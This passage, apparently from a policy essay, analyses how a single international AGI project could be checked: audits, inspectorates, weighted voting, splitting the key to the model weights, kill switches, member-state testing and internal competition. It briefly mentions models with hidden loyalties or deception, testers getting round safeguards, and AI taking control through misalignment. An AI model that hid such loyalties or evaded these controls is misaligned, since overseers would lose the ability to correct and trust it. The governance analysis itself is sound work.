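The legal protection against retaliation is narrower. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found suppressed results might not qualify. The danger also has to be "specific and substantial", which is nearly the same obstacle Hastings-Woodhouse found in federal law. Fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the strictest rules cover, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue.

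The developer has to publish a redacted version of the audit, but sources disagree about which version the state will see. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, writes that Illinois will receive the redacted version, while National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that it will get the full one. If the state sees only the company's redacted version, it will have trouble telling whether the redactions hide trade secrets or failures.

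TechNet, an industry group, objected that the law would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). That is true of some questions, such as whether a company has dealt adequately with a catastrophic risk, but much less true of whether it ran the tests it had promised. Cooley, another law firm, warns clients in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) that audit reports could become evidence against them in investigations or lawsuits. Companies may therefore press auditors to word their findings vaguely.

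Neither arrangement would transfer easily to an international project. Illinois could not enforce its law against an organisation with immunity. An auditor whose only possible client was the project would have the same reason to soften its criticism as an evaluator with no other developer to study.

### When inspectors take the project's side

Like evaluators who share offices with developers, inspectors may gradually adopt the project's point of view, which is known as capture. They may also want to avoid blame for delaying something their governments badly want. A captured inspectorate could still look busy by checking every form and training certificate while avoiding the question of whether the director misled the board.

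Putting the inspectorate under the member states would protect it from the director but not from the members, who may be just as impatient. The AEC's commissioners were public officials, and they approved Fermi 1 against the advice of their own experts. Publishing that advice helped, because Congress could then act. If the project is secret, the inspectorate could have the right to send its findings to national parliaments' security committees without permission from the project or its sponsoring ministers.

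Member states could also test the inspectors by staging violations, so that they could discover lax inspection before an accident exposed it. With the agreement of a few senior staff, they might arrange for a team to leave a harmless test result out of a report, or to start a small training run without the right approval. An inspectorate that caught half of such violations would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing ten in a row, so if it missed all ten, the members would have good reason to replace its leaders.

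A small inspectorate with outside backing may therefore be more useful than a large one that answers to the director. It could still fail if all the project's members wanted it to. France's regulator could hold up ITER because its power came from French law, not from the project's members. No country yet has an AI regulator with comparable experience and authority, so the founders of an AGI project would first have to create the regulator that would oversee them.

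## Access and voting rights of member states

Like the French regulator that held up ITER, member governments have power that no director gave them, and an AGI project could use it as a further check. A treaty could give them four kinds of right:

- Information: a member can read test results, safety cases and incident reports.
- Use: it can run the project's models, either for its own purposes or to test them.
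- Voting: it can help to approve or refuse a decision.
- Physical control: it can stop the project without persuading anyone, for example by switching off a data centre.

A government may have information, use of a model, a vote, or physical control without having the others. If Canada, one of the nine founders of Intelsat for AGI, feared that a new model had a hidden dangerous ability, it would need information to know where to look, use of the model to test its suspicion, and a vote to oppose deployment. It would need physical control if somebody deployed the model anyway.

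### Votes in proportion to equity

Under MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought, members vote in proportion to their equity, meaning their share of ownership:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing, which have refrained from frontier training | 10% |
| Other members, including companies, by purchase | 23% |

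The US holds 52% of the votes, so it could make most decisions alone, as these need only a simple majority. A major decision needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The other members together hold only 48% of the votes, so the US could also block any major decision.

Together, the nine founders hold 67%, just enough to reach two thirds without anybody else. If the eight other founders had equal shares, each would hold just under 2%, and if any one of them left, the remaining founders would need votes from other members to reach two thirds.

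The allies' power comes mainly from the rule that two thirds of the nine founders must approve a major decision. That means six must agree, so any four can block it, however little equity they hold. Without this rule, the eight allies could not block anything by themselves, because they have only 15% of the votes and would need a third. They would need a large partner. If China bought all 23 points on sale, for example, it and the allies would together have 38%.

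The founders' rule appears only in the main part of MacAskill's note. The draft treaty in his appendix requires two thirds of the votes for a major decision and does not mention the founders' agreement. This may be an oversight, but a government that signed the draft as written would give up its main protection.

Companies could make the problem worse. They can buy equity but get no votes, and MacAskill leaves open whether their shares count towards the total used to calculate the two-thirds threshold. The table shows how large the American share of the votes would become if company shares were excluded. These figures are calculations and not part of his proposal.

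| Equity that carries no vote | US share of the votes |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Half of the 23 points, bought by companies | 58.8% |
| All 23 points, bought by companies | 67.5% (52/77) |
| Those 23 points and the 10 for countries in good standing | 77.6% (52/67) |

The last case is possible because only countries with more than 1% of the investment sit on the board of governors, and countries in good standing would receive their equity as a benefit.

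The US would hold two thirds of the vote once 22 points carried no vote. It might start with that share, since the project would sell the 23 points in stages and would have sold none on its first day. Under the draft treaty, the US could then make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty.

The founders could prevent this by restoring their own rule. They could also count every share in the total, whether or not its owner can vote. If companies held all 23 points, the US would then need 14.7 of the remaining 25 points to pass a major decision, and the eight allies could block it by voting together.

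The list of major decisions matters as much as the threshold. The draft treaty's list includes which company builds the AI, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and limits on the model's specification, such as a ban on loyalty to any one country or person. It leaves out starting a training run and choosing who evaluates the model. The US could apparently decide both alone, unless the project's responsible scaling policy (its rules on which safeguards a more capable model needs) prevented this. Members would have to adopt that policy by a two-thirds vote.

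Enforcing the treaty also counts as a major decision, so if the US broke its promises, it could block the vote to enforce them. A high threshold makes it harder for members to act rashly, but also harder to stop something already happening.

### How Intelsat and CERN voted

The original Intelsat also began with an American majority. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US had about 60% of the votes at first and could never fall below 50.5%. The 1964 treaty, published as the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), protected the allies on 14 listed matters, including the type of satellite, budgets and launches. Decisions on these matters needed at least 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than the largest member held, so the US needed at least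 some European support.

That is close to MacAskill's two-thirds rule, under which the US would need 14.7 points besides its own 52. But the 1964 agreement also had a quorum, so a meeting could take decisions only if the members present held at least 8.5 points more than the largest member. The allies could have stopped even ordinary business by staying away together. MacAskill's draft has no quorum, and adding one would give the allies some influence over the decisions that the US could otherwise take alone.

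Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. The voting rules may still have mattered, because governments bargain differently when they know who would win a vote.

A permanent treaty replaced the interim one in 1973. Under the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), which reproduces the text, no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the others shared any excess equally. The board could pass a substantive decision in either of two ways:

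- at least four governors voted for it, and they held two thirds of the votes
- all the governors except three voted for it, however few votes they held

On a board of 20, 17 governors could therefore overrule the US, which would need three others to block a decision. An AGI project could use the second rule for decisions to stop. If six of the nine founders wanted to withdraw a dangerous model, the project would have to withdraw it, however much equity the other three held. The US might accept this more easily than a general cap on its votes, because nobody could use the rule to make the project do something new.

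The US gave up its majority partly because it had promised to renegotiate in exchange for a quick start on favourable terms. MacAskill's treaty is also provisional, but its permanent version could arrive as late as five years after AGI. Forethought points out that the US may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance is likely to grow. A country that already had AGI might see little reason to weaken its control.

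CERN gives each member state one vote. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires the votes of two thirds of all member states to appoint or dismiss a Director-General or approve a new programme, so staying away has the same effect as voting no. If six of nine members attended a meeting, four would be two thirds of those present, but all six would have to agree to reach two thirds of the membership. CERN still uses this rule, and applied it, for example, to approve new terms of reference for its finance committee in the *Mandat du Comité des finances* (2022).

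Amendments to CERN's convention need every member's written acceptance, so a majority cannot vote away a minority's rights. But a state generally loses its vote once its unpaid contributions exceed what it owes for the current year and the one before. The US is unlikely to accept one vote per country in a project it mostly pays for, but it might agree that any change to the founders' protections needs every founder's consent.

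The European laboratory designed by Petropoulos and colleagues falls somewhere in between:

| Organisation | How members vote | What an important decision needs | Can the largest member block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | By quota, with about 60% for the US | The largest member's votes plus 12.5 points | Yes |
| Intelsat, 1973 | By use of the system, up to 40% | Four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all governors but three | Only with three others |
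| CERN | One vote per state | Two thirds of members, or all of them | Only if the decision must be unanimous |
| CERN for AI | Partly by investment | A weighted supermajority | Depends on the weights |
| Intelsat for AGI | By equity, with 52% for the US | Two thirds of the votes and of the founders | Yes |

In the European plan, the European Commission might also have a seat to break ties. Decisions on expansion and other strategic matters could require supermajorities of both the founders and all full members, much like MacAskill's rule.

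Two details of that plan could make it harder for a government to object. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each country's representative, so members might reject a well-informed critic. They could also suspend or expel a country for "deliberate obstruction" of the laboratory's mission. Petropoulos and colleagues have good reason to want this power, and they cite Russia's veto at the United Nations as a warning. But an impatient majority could see a country's repeated votes against risky models as obstruction. The treaty should state that voting no on safety grounds is not obstruction.

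### Splitting the key to the weights

Voting rights mean little if the losing side can ignore the result. MacAskill particularly fears that the US might take over the data centres once the project has built AGI. He therefore proposes, if technically feasible, encrypting the model weights so that nobody can decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agree. The footnotes in Forethought's newsletter version suggest doing this with Shamir's Secret Sharing.

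The project would encrypt the weights with a very long secret number, called a key, and divide the key among the founders. In the simplest version, any two founders must cooperate to recover the key. Suppose the key is 7. The project chooses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each founder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and so on. Any two founders can draw the line and read the key where it crosses the axis. A single founder cannot, because a line through one point could cross the axis anywhere.

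To require six holders instead of two, the project would use a curve with more bends:

y = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

It would choose the five numbers a₁ to a₅ at random and give each of the nine founders one point on the curve. Six points are enough to work out the whole curve, and therefore the key. Five points are consistent with every possible key. (Real systems replace each result with its remainder after division by a large prime number, so that the size of a share does not give the key away.)

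Splitting the key among the founders is much safer than giving each of them a full copy. If each founder had a 10% chance of letting a spy steal what it held, the chance that at least one of nine full copies would leak is 61%. If each founder held only a share of the key, a thief would need six shares, and the chance of getting them is about one in 16,000. Both figures assume that the founders' risks are independent, which is unlikely. A weakness in software that all nine used to store their shares could expose every share at once.

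A split key protects stored weights better than weights in use, because chips need the decrypted weights to run a model. Once six founders have agreed to start the model, whoever controls the data centre may be able to copy the weights, unless special hardware prevents this. Training is even harder to protect, because the weights change constantly and the founders cannot meet to approve every step. The US could therefore seize a new model during training, before anybody had split the key.

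Any six of the eight allies could also decrypt a stored model without American consent. The US would probably object, and could ask for a second lock that only it could open. The allies would lose little by agreeing, since the US can already block deployment. A more awkward problem is that four founders could make a stored model unusable by withholding or losing their shares. That would be a sensible safeguard for a new model, but a serious obstacle if the project needed an older one to repair a hospital system or defend against a cyberattack.

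### Kill switches

A kill switch would let members stop a model that was already running. MacAskill proposes putting one in each data centre and giving the leaders of all the founding countries access to it. He does not specify whether one leader could use it alone.

If any one government could use the shutdown switch alone, there would be more false alarms. Suppose each of nine governments had a 2% chance of using it by mistake in any one year, independently of the others. The project would then have a 17% chance of at least one mistaken shutdown a year. If two governments had to act together, the chance would fall to about 1.3%. But a government with good evidence of danger would first have to persuade another, perhaps while a model was spreading to other computers.

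The host country could also interfere with the switch. Half of the data centres would be in the US, where American guards could keep foreign officials away from the switch or engineers could disconnect it. The switch would also not affect copies of the model in places the founders did not know about.

MacAskill thinks the US might well refuse to accept these switches. The footnotes in Forethought's newsletter version offer a milder alternative, in which each founding member owns some of the project's chips and can destroy them if it thinks others have broken the agreement. If the US owned half the chips, the allies could punish a takeover by destroying the other half, but they couldn't prevent it, because the US could carry on more slowly with its own chips.

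Destroying billions of euros' worth of chips would also be a disproportionate response to one worrying test result. If members want to use physical control to guard against technical errors, they need a switch that does no lasting damage. For example, any founder could have the right to disconnect a model for 48 hours while the other members examined that founder's evidence.

Some members have leverage beyond their treaty rights. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips. MacAskill suggests that countries in the chip supply chain could press the US to join an international project by threatening to withhold supplies. They could repeat the threat if the US later broke the treaty. But Forethought's study of Intelsat notes that the US could stop depending on these countries once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. The allies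 would then have the least leverage when they most feared a takeover.

### Members that can test models

Split keys, switches and voting thresholds make it harder for one country to seize the project. They do much less to catch an honest technical mistake, because a government that believes a model is safe has no reason to withhold consent.

If the project's evaluators miss a dangerous flaw and send the same reassuring report to all nine founders, the founders will probably all approve the model. Requiring nine votes instead of six would not help, because the founders' errors are almost perfectly correlated.

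Members can reduce that risk only if some of them test models themselves. MacAskill's draft treaty defines a safe model as one that people have "extensively tested", but does not specify who should test it. It gives members profits, votes and the right to buy advanced chips, but lists no right to examine a model before release. Countries in good standing can buy access to the models the project chooses to offer. They would therefore see a model only after the project had approved it, just as developers today see a rival's model only after its release.

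Separate tests by a few members could help a lot. If three founders each had a test team that missed 10% of dangerous flaws, all three teams would miss the same flaw only about 1.7% of the time, even if some flaws were hard for every team to find, as in the earlier example.

Three founders cannot block a decision that six can approve. Even if all three found the same danger, they would need to persuade a fourth government that had done no tests of its own. Whenever a member's tests found a serious problem, the treaty could require a delay in the vote until another team had tried to reproduce the result. One government could then raise an alarm without having a permanent veto.

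Governments differ in how well they could do this testing. In early 2025, Petropoulos and colleagues described the British and Canadian AI safety institutes as well resourced. They also praised the British institute for cutting through red tape, while the European Union's AI Office had struggled to attract well-known leaders and technical talent.

A small founder such as New Zealand might prefer to share an institute with others. Sharing would save money, but if most members used the same tests from Britain, they would all miss whatever those tests missed. Members could instead specialise, with some institutes studying hacking and others studying biological weapons or deception. They would still need at least two institutes for each danger so that specialists could check each other's work.

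An institute would need the same access to the model as the project's own evaluators, several weeks before the vote. Otherwise, the project could easily meet the formal terms of a testing right by offering a heavily filtered model two days before the deadline.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose that member representatives have independent expert advisers who could see enough of the laboratory's work to give a useful opinion. These advisers might notice a gap in a safety case, and they would be more useful if they could also order new tests.

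National institutes would have more reason than the project's own teams to look for faults, especially a hidden loyalty to another member state, when their governments do not fully trust one another. This distrust could partly replace the suspicion with which rival companies examine each other's products.

A government might also exaggerate a danger to slow down a project that benefited its neighbour more. If its testers found a way around a model's safeguards, its spies might want to keep the method secret and use it. The treaty should require every institute to send its findings to all the founders, although it would be hard to prove that a government had withheld any.

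MacAskill says in the newsletter version that he has become more hesitant about an international project, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment. If they do, members will need their rights mainly for protection against a takeover, which is the strongest part of his plan. The missing right to test models is a serious gap if commercial incentives fail to solve alignment.

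### Who sees what

If every member kept its own copy of the weights for testing, leaks would be more likely. It would be safer for each institute to send staff to a secure room at the project, where they could run their own tests but not copy the model.

Governments could also make the project more secure. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, which found that without government help, developers may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their weights. But a government that can help protect the weights also has intelligence agencies that might want to copy them.

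Several designs therefore give some members more access than others. In the plan by Petropoulos and colleagues, full members would vote and see the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and could join only less sensitive work, such as basic research or products that run in the cloud. Forethought's study of Intelsat suggests full technical access for a few founders and limited access for everyone else.

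Tiered access is sensible for security, but it leaves members in the lower tier dependent on those above them. In Intelsat for AGI, a country that bought equity later would have votes, but tiered access could mean voting on models it could not test. It could at least receive the national institutes' conclusions, with dangerous technical details removed.

National law can also defeat a right to information. The original Intelsat promised its members free access to inventions and technical data, but American export controls made it hard for the organisation to get information from military satellite systems. CERN's convention lets a member withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its security. This exception causes few problems at CERN because the organisation does no military work and publishes its results. In an AGI project, the US could use a similar clause to withhold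 almost anything about the data centres on its territory. A treaty could allow a security exception but exclude test results and incident reports from it.

Seconded staff, who remain employed by their own government while working at the project, might learn things that never appear in official reports. Their careers would not depend entirely on the project's director, so they could be more willing to pass on bad news. Petropoulos and colleagues also see a benefit in scientists taking new techniques home, but this would be a leak if the project were trying to stop dangerous methods from spreading.

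CERN's rules would not allow staff to monitor work on behalf of their governments. The convention forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and outside scientists who work there come under the Director-General's authority. The rules protect the organisation from political interference, but they would make a poor basis for independent testing.

An AGI project could keep its own researchers separate from testers who work for member governments. The researchers would work only for the project and take any concerns to its inspectorate. The testers would work openly for their governments and report to them, while following the project's security rules. The director could remove a tester for copying secrets, but not for writing an unfavourable report.

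### When members cannot agree

More rights for members also mean more ways to block a decision. Petropoulos and colleagues worry that their laboratory could become paralysed as it grows, and that governments would favour projects that help their own industries. For example, a founding member with a blocking vote might hold up a safe model until the project agreed to build a data centre on its territory.

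The original Intelsat had a rule for breaking deadlocks. If members could not agree within 60 days on certain matters, such as contracts or launches needed for the first global system, the US needed only 8.5 points of votes from other members instead of 12.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 points, so the European members could delay these decisions but not block them.

An AGI project could use the same rule for budgets and building contracts, but should not use it for deploying a model, because a disputed model does not become safer after 60 days. If members cannot agree, a new model should stay undeployed.

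If withdrawing a model already in use takes a two-thirds vote, a deadlock will keep it running even after several members have found a serious fault. Members could avoid this by approving each model for only six months at a time and requiring another two-thirds vote to renew it. Those who wanted to keep the model would then have to answer the institutes' findings since the last vote. A sudden withdrawal could disrupt businesses and public services that rely on the model, so the project would have to keep an older, well-tested one ready to replace it.

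The treaty could discourage governments from using safety objections as bargaining tools by requiring each objector to describe a test result that would change its mind. If the model achieved that result, the objection would lapse. This could work quite well for objections about hacking skills, which testers can measure, but it would work badly for objections about hidden deception, because there may be no known test yet that should satisfy an honest objector.

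## What one authority over all the teams takes away

Parallel teams, separate evaluators, an inspectorate and member states with their own testers would each catch different errors. But they would all exist under one treaty, and most would share a budget. If a check became inconvenient, the director might overrule it, cut its funding or merge it with a more compliant body, none of which a company can do to a rival without buying it first. If the rules prevented the director from doing this, the founding governments could change them.

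Suppose a project has three checks that each miss 10% of dangerous systems, independently of one another. All three would miss only one in a thousand. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the leadership overrides all three when it matters. If q is the chance of an override and p is the chance that each check misses, the chance that a dangerous system gets through is

q + (1 − q)·p³

which comes to about 5.1%. A fourth check would only lower this to about 5.0%, but halving the chance of an override would lower it to 2.6%. A project with several reasonable checks should therefore make them harder to override before it adds another.

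In a 2024 note for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one Western AGI project with several. They ask what would stop a central project "from ignoring the checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power", and say they have seen no plan that is nearly robust enough. MacAskill's later idea of splitting the key to the model weights is a partial answer. It would make a seizure by one government harder but would not restrain founders who agreed with one another.

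The same authority would extend to the AI. Somebody has to decide whose instructions it follows when its written rules are unclear, and Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) says the obvious choice would probably be the project's governing board. If AI did most of the research, the board would depend less on human researchers, who can refuse an order or resign.

### Where a dissenter could go

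An employee who loses an argument at a company can join a competitor or start one, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. Even if few people leave, managers have a reason to listen to those who might.

MAGIC would deliberately remove this option. Hausenloy and colleagues would have its scientists sign secrecy agreements and non-compete clauses, which would bar them from similar AI projects after they left. Since scientists would have no lawful competitor to join, the non-compete clause would matter mainly because it might keep a dissenter out of a national testing institute, where her knowledge would be most useful.

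The best response is to create other places to work under the treaty. A researcher could have the right to move to another team, to the evaluators or to a member state's institute without losing her salary or security clearance. Several member states make that right more credible, because one government could employ a researcher whom the director and the other governments wanted to silence.

But the institute would only let her criticise the project. If she thought the project's whole approach was wrong, she could not show that a different one worked unless somebody gave her the computing power to try it. A competitor might give it to her in the hope of profit.

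### Survival and replacement

If one company collapses after an accident, its competitors still have staff, data centres and working models, but if a single project collapsed, nothing comparable might be left. Its members might therefore hesitate to close it even when they had good reason to. The project could reduce this problem by putting its parallel teams in separate legal bodies, each able to keep working if another closed. To survive the closure of the main office, each body would need its own staff contracts and its own copies of important records.

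A company that performs badly can also lose its customers to a competitor. A project with a monopoly doesn't face this threat, but Intelsat for AGI could create a similar one, because the treaty body would hire companies to do the work and could replace them later. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the body would own the resulting models and other intellectual property, so a new contractor could start from the existing model.

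The voting rules make replacing the company harder. The choice of contractor is a major decision, so the US could block a change by itself, even if every other member had lost confidence in the company. Members could instead sign a fixed-term contract that ended unless members with two thirds of the votes renewed it, so that the company's supporters, rather than its critics, would have to win the vote.

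This would work only if another company could take over. If one contractor had trained all the frontier models for five years, its former competitors would probably have lost their best people. The treaty body would have to keep a second contractor able to take over, perhaps by paying it to train smaller models and examine the first contractor's models.

Member states would give up the threat of building a rival programme. MacAskill suggests that the other democracies could press the US to accept a joint project by threatening to build an "Airbus for AGI" to compete with America's programme. Once they joined, they could not lawfully build it without the project's permission.

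### Freedom to refuse a common decision

Rival companies do not have to follow one another's decisions. If four of them use a new training method and a fifth thinks it unsafe, the fifth can carry on without it, and a comparison of its models with theirs may later show that the four were wrong. In a single project, the leadership could require every team to use the method, and there would be no such comparison.

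The fifth company can also refuse to stop when the other four think it should. A project could keep the useful part of this freedom by letting its teams be more cautious than the common rule requires, but not less. A team could decline to use a method or require more tests of its own model, but it could not ignore a halt. Member states could have a similar right to keep a model out of data centres on their territory.

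A team that used this right would often fall behind the others, and the leadership might punish it by cutting its next budget. The team would therefore be free to use the right only if its funding were protected.

### How far a charter can protect the checks

Budgets fixed for several years would give a team some security, particularly if they ended at different times. If five teams each had a five-year budget and one came up for renewal each year, a hostile leadership could cut off only one in the first year. The treaty should guarantee each team a share of the project's computing power rather than a fixed amount. If the project doubled its computing power every year, a team with a fixed amount would fall from 10% of the total to about 0.6% in four years.

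The charter could also require every founder's consent to abolish a team or inspectorate. This would protect a check from closure, but the check could still be ignored. Outside patrons can help prevent both, as Livermore's did when the Atomic Energy Commission opposed a second weapons laboratory. If an override in the opening example needed the support of two governments, each with an independent 5% chance of giving it, the chance of an override would drop to 0.25%, and the chance of a dangerous system getting through to about 0.35%. In practice, an emergency that persuaded one government would probably persuade the other.

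If the checking teams could publish, they would reach readers outside the project's control. A general right to publish would conflict sharply with the MAGIC proposal, which calls for the project to vet research before sharing it even with scientists from member countries, because a technique for getting more out of small, constrained models might make large models much more capable. But a team could publish its verdict without its methods. A statement such as "We advised against deployment, and the director has our reasons" would show a parliament that it ought to ask questions while revealing very little to a competitor.

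Finally, the monopoly could expire. Forethought recommends an explicitly temporary arrangement, because people will be better at designing a permanent one after more thought and with AI's help. The draft treaty follows this advice, but it only sets a deadline for new governance arrangements, and the permanent treaty could continue the monopoly. To restore competition, the founders would have to write into the first treaty that the exclusive rights end on a certain date unless members renew them.

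Even then, the ban might expire too late. The same note describes a very fast intelligence explosion, after which the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. It might be able to disarm other countries or stop them from developing comparable AI before the ban ended. Ending the ban before AGI is built would be safer in this respect, but companies could race to prepare for that date, and some would need to be capable of competing by then.

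### Would the teams race one another?

The opposite objection is that internal teams would compete too much. Forethought notes that some racing between teams could continue inside a single project, so centralising might reduce racing by less than its supporters expect.

How hard teams race depends largely on how much more the winner gets than the loser. Suppose two teams are equally likely to finish a model first. By skipping a month of tests, a team could raise its chance from 50% to 70%, but it would add five percentage points to its risk of a serious accident, in which it would lose 200 units. If finishing first is worth 100 units more than finishing second, a team that skips the tests gains 20 units on average from the better chance of winning and loses 10 from the added risk, so both teams have a reason to skip them. If both do, each again has a 50% chance of winning, but with a higher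 risk of an accident.

If the project guaranteed the losing team's budget and jobs, first place might be worth only 20 units more than second. A team that skipped the tests would then gain 4 units but still lose 10, so both teams would test. With these numbers, a team loses by skipping the tests whenever the gap between first and second place is below 50 units. The project can choose that gap, while competing companies mostly have to accept the one set by the market.

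A single authority could not remove the gap completely, because scientists also want to be first for the sake of their reputations. Los Alamos and Livermore were bitter rivals even though the government made sure that both had work. But a single authority has the advantage that it can order both teams to test for another month, so neither loses its place.

Governments could get some of the same benefit by regulating several companies. Hadshar and Davidson think this is feasible, so they think a single project should be compared with a well-regulated market rather than an uncontrolled race. They admit that regulation may fail, particularly in a field this new.

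### Secrecy and scrutiny

Some critics would say that a project secure enough to protect AGI would be too secretive for its teams to check one another. MAGIC's separate compartments support this view.

However, the project could tell outsiders very little and still let a second team inside the same secure site see the test results, the training records and the model. American weapons designers have reviewed each other's secret work in this way for decades. Each additional team adds people who could leak or spy, but it need not add another computer network for thieves to attack.

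Separate projects add a risk of theft. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from one central project. If it had to divide its efforts among three projects, and so had a 33% chance against each, it would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. But a central project might not be that much safer. Forethought points out that it could provoke earlier and more serious attacks, and that it would have more staff and buildings to protect if it grew much larger than the companies it replaced.

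Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which had about 130,000 workers at its peak, as proof that a large project can keep secrets. The public didn't find out, but Soviet spies obtained details of the bomb's design. An AGI project could similarly hide its mistakes from well-meaning critics but fail to protect its weights from a determined thief.

Secrecy therefore leaves room for teams to scrutinize each other, but it removes most scrutiny by outsiders. That is a serious loss if the danger is that the leadership will order a secret loyalty built into a model, because teams under the same leadership might be afraid to look for one. *AI-enabled power grabs*, published by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, recommends developing technical inspection methods that can detect such hidden aims. An inspection would be more convincing if somebody outside the project's chain of command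 carried it out.

### For and against a single project

Hausenloy and colleagues make the firmest case for a monopoly, but they describe MAGIC as only one possible answer and say that an outside auditing mechanism could complement it. Such a mechanism could provide at least some of the independence that their design lacks.

MacAskill tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option. He prefers a coalition of democracies to one country because each government would demand protection against the others and few democratic leaders want to become dictators. If each of nine leaders had an independent 5% chance of turning authoritarian, the chance of at least five doing so would be about one in 30,000. But that figure is relevant only to decisions that need broad agreement. Under his voting scheme, the US can make most other decisions alone, so the risk for those is still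 the 5% chance that its leader turns authoritarian.

Forethought also gives a reason for leaving authoritarian countries out of a coalition. A survey in 24 countries found that 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project. Public opinion is only a rough guide to what governments would do, and 31% is still high.

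Hadshar and Davidson think it is very unclear whether centralising Western AGI development in one project would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitor and would work more closely with the US government. It would also have less reason to sell its best AI to everyone else, which would leave the rest of the world weaker in comparison.

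They doubt that centralising would do much to prevent AI from taking control. China might respond by speeding up its work and trying harder to steal the weights. A larger American lead would give the US more time to pause, but if the US had centralised to beat China, its leaders might find a pause politically difficult.

Much of the disagreement is about whether misalignment or dictatorship is the more likely disaster. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone with a much higher estimate might accept more concentrated power in exchange for fewer reckless developers. But MacAskill also worries about dictatorship, so the two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hadshar and Davidson also think that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more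 than the number of projects.

A more general argument against central power is that it can change how the people who hold it behave. Most organisations behave well partly because they need customers, partners and a good reputation. An organisation that no longer needs anybody's approval loses that pressure, and subordinates may stop bringing its leaders bad news. This could happen even to well-meaning leaders, and it is particularly damaging to internal checks, which depend on somebody at the top wanting to hear about mistakes.

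Supporters of a monopoly reply that every additional project is another chance to build something dangerous. But more projects also make it more likely that someone discovers how to build AI safely. If each project independently had a 20% chance of producing a dangerous system and a 30% chance of finding a reliable safety method, going from one project to three would raise the chance of a dangerous system from 20% to 49% and the chance of a discovery from 30% to 66%. The extra projects would be worthwhile only if the discovery came before a dangerous system and the other projects adopted it. Someone who accepts both arguments might prefer two or three projects to one or six.

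### Designs that keep some rivals

Several designs fall between a monopoly and an open market. The table compares how far each would restore what a single project takes away.

| Design | Somewhere else to work | A developer that survives a failure | A credible replacement | Freedom to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several regulated companies that must test one another's models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for a halt |
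| Monopoly on pre-training only | Among companies that adapt the model | Not for pre-training | Not for pre-training | Companies can decline to sell a model |
| Monopoly on the most dangerous abilities only | Yes, in other fields | Yes, in other fields | Yes, in other fields | Yes, in other fields |
| Open global investment, several companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the host country's rules |
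| Open global investment, one company | No | No | Shareholders can replace the managers | No |

Hadshar and Davidson suggest that several projects could continue if each needed a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable model. As a condition of approval, that body could require two competitors to test the model before release. If five companies each had one model, each company would have to test two others. Nobody seems to have worked out a compulsory scheme like this in detail, but it would extend the testing that Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily did on each other's models in 2025.

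The scheme would restore almost everything a monopoly removes, but the companies would still race. A company could raise a false alarm to delay a competitor, so a third party would have to repeat any test with an alarming result within a fixed time. Each company would want to show its competitors as little of its methods as possible, and a tester with limited access would miss more. A mistaken approval by the central body would matter less than a mistake by a monopolist, because each company could still decide not to go ahead.

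Another of their suggestions would limit the monopoly to pre-training and safety testing. The central project would have to give several private companies access to models nearly as good as its best, and the companies would do the later training and sell the results. This would end the race for ever-larger training runs, but customers would still have a choice, and the companies could expose flaws in one another's products. A researcher who fell out with the central project could work for one of these companies.

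However, every product would be built from the same starting model. A flaw from pre-training could appear in all of them, and no company would have an independently trained model to compare its own with. The project could also favour some companies when giving access, so someone outside the project would have to enforce equal terms.

Forethought's note describes a related rule that would require the leading project to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If the leader failed, another developer could continue from a fairly recent model. But each sale would create another place from which the weights could be stolen, and a buyer could remove the model's safeguards.

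One proposal in Forethought's series on international projects would restrict only the most dangerous AI abilities, above all AI research, and let industry continue to develop useful ones such as forecasting. This would keep many skilled outsiders in business and reduce their opposition to the treaty. The proposal's author is uncertain whether it is technically possible, since a model that is good at reasoning and programming may also be good at AI research. The restriction would also leave the central project without a competitor in AI research, where its errors could do the most harm.

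Under a proposal called open global investment, one or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. Some shares might carry one vote and others ten or a thousand, and a cap might prevent any country from owning more than perhaps 20%. The host government would set safety rules and could stop a dangerous product, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies. Investors, including powerful ones abroad, would have a financial reason to defend the companies' independence.

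Giving the work to several companies would preserve competition and the racing that goes with it. If one company did the work, most of the functions that a state monopoly loses would be lost too, especially since the favoured company might buy up its competitors. Shareholders could replace its managers, but they would rarely know enough to challenge a safety case, and many would want the profits from an early release.

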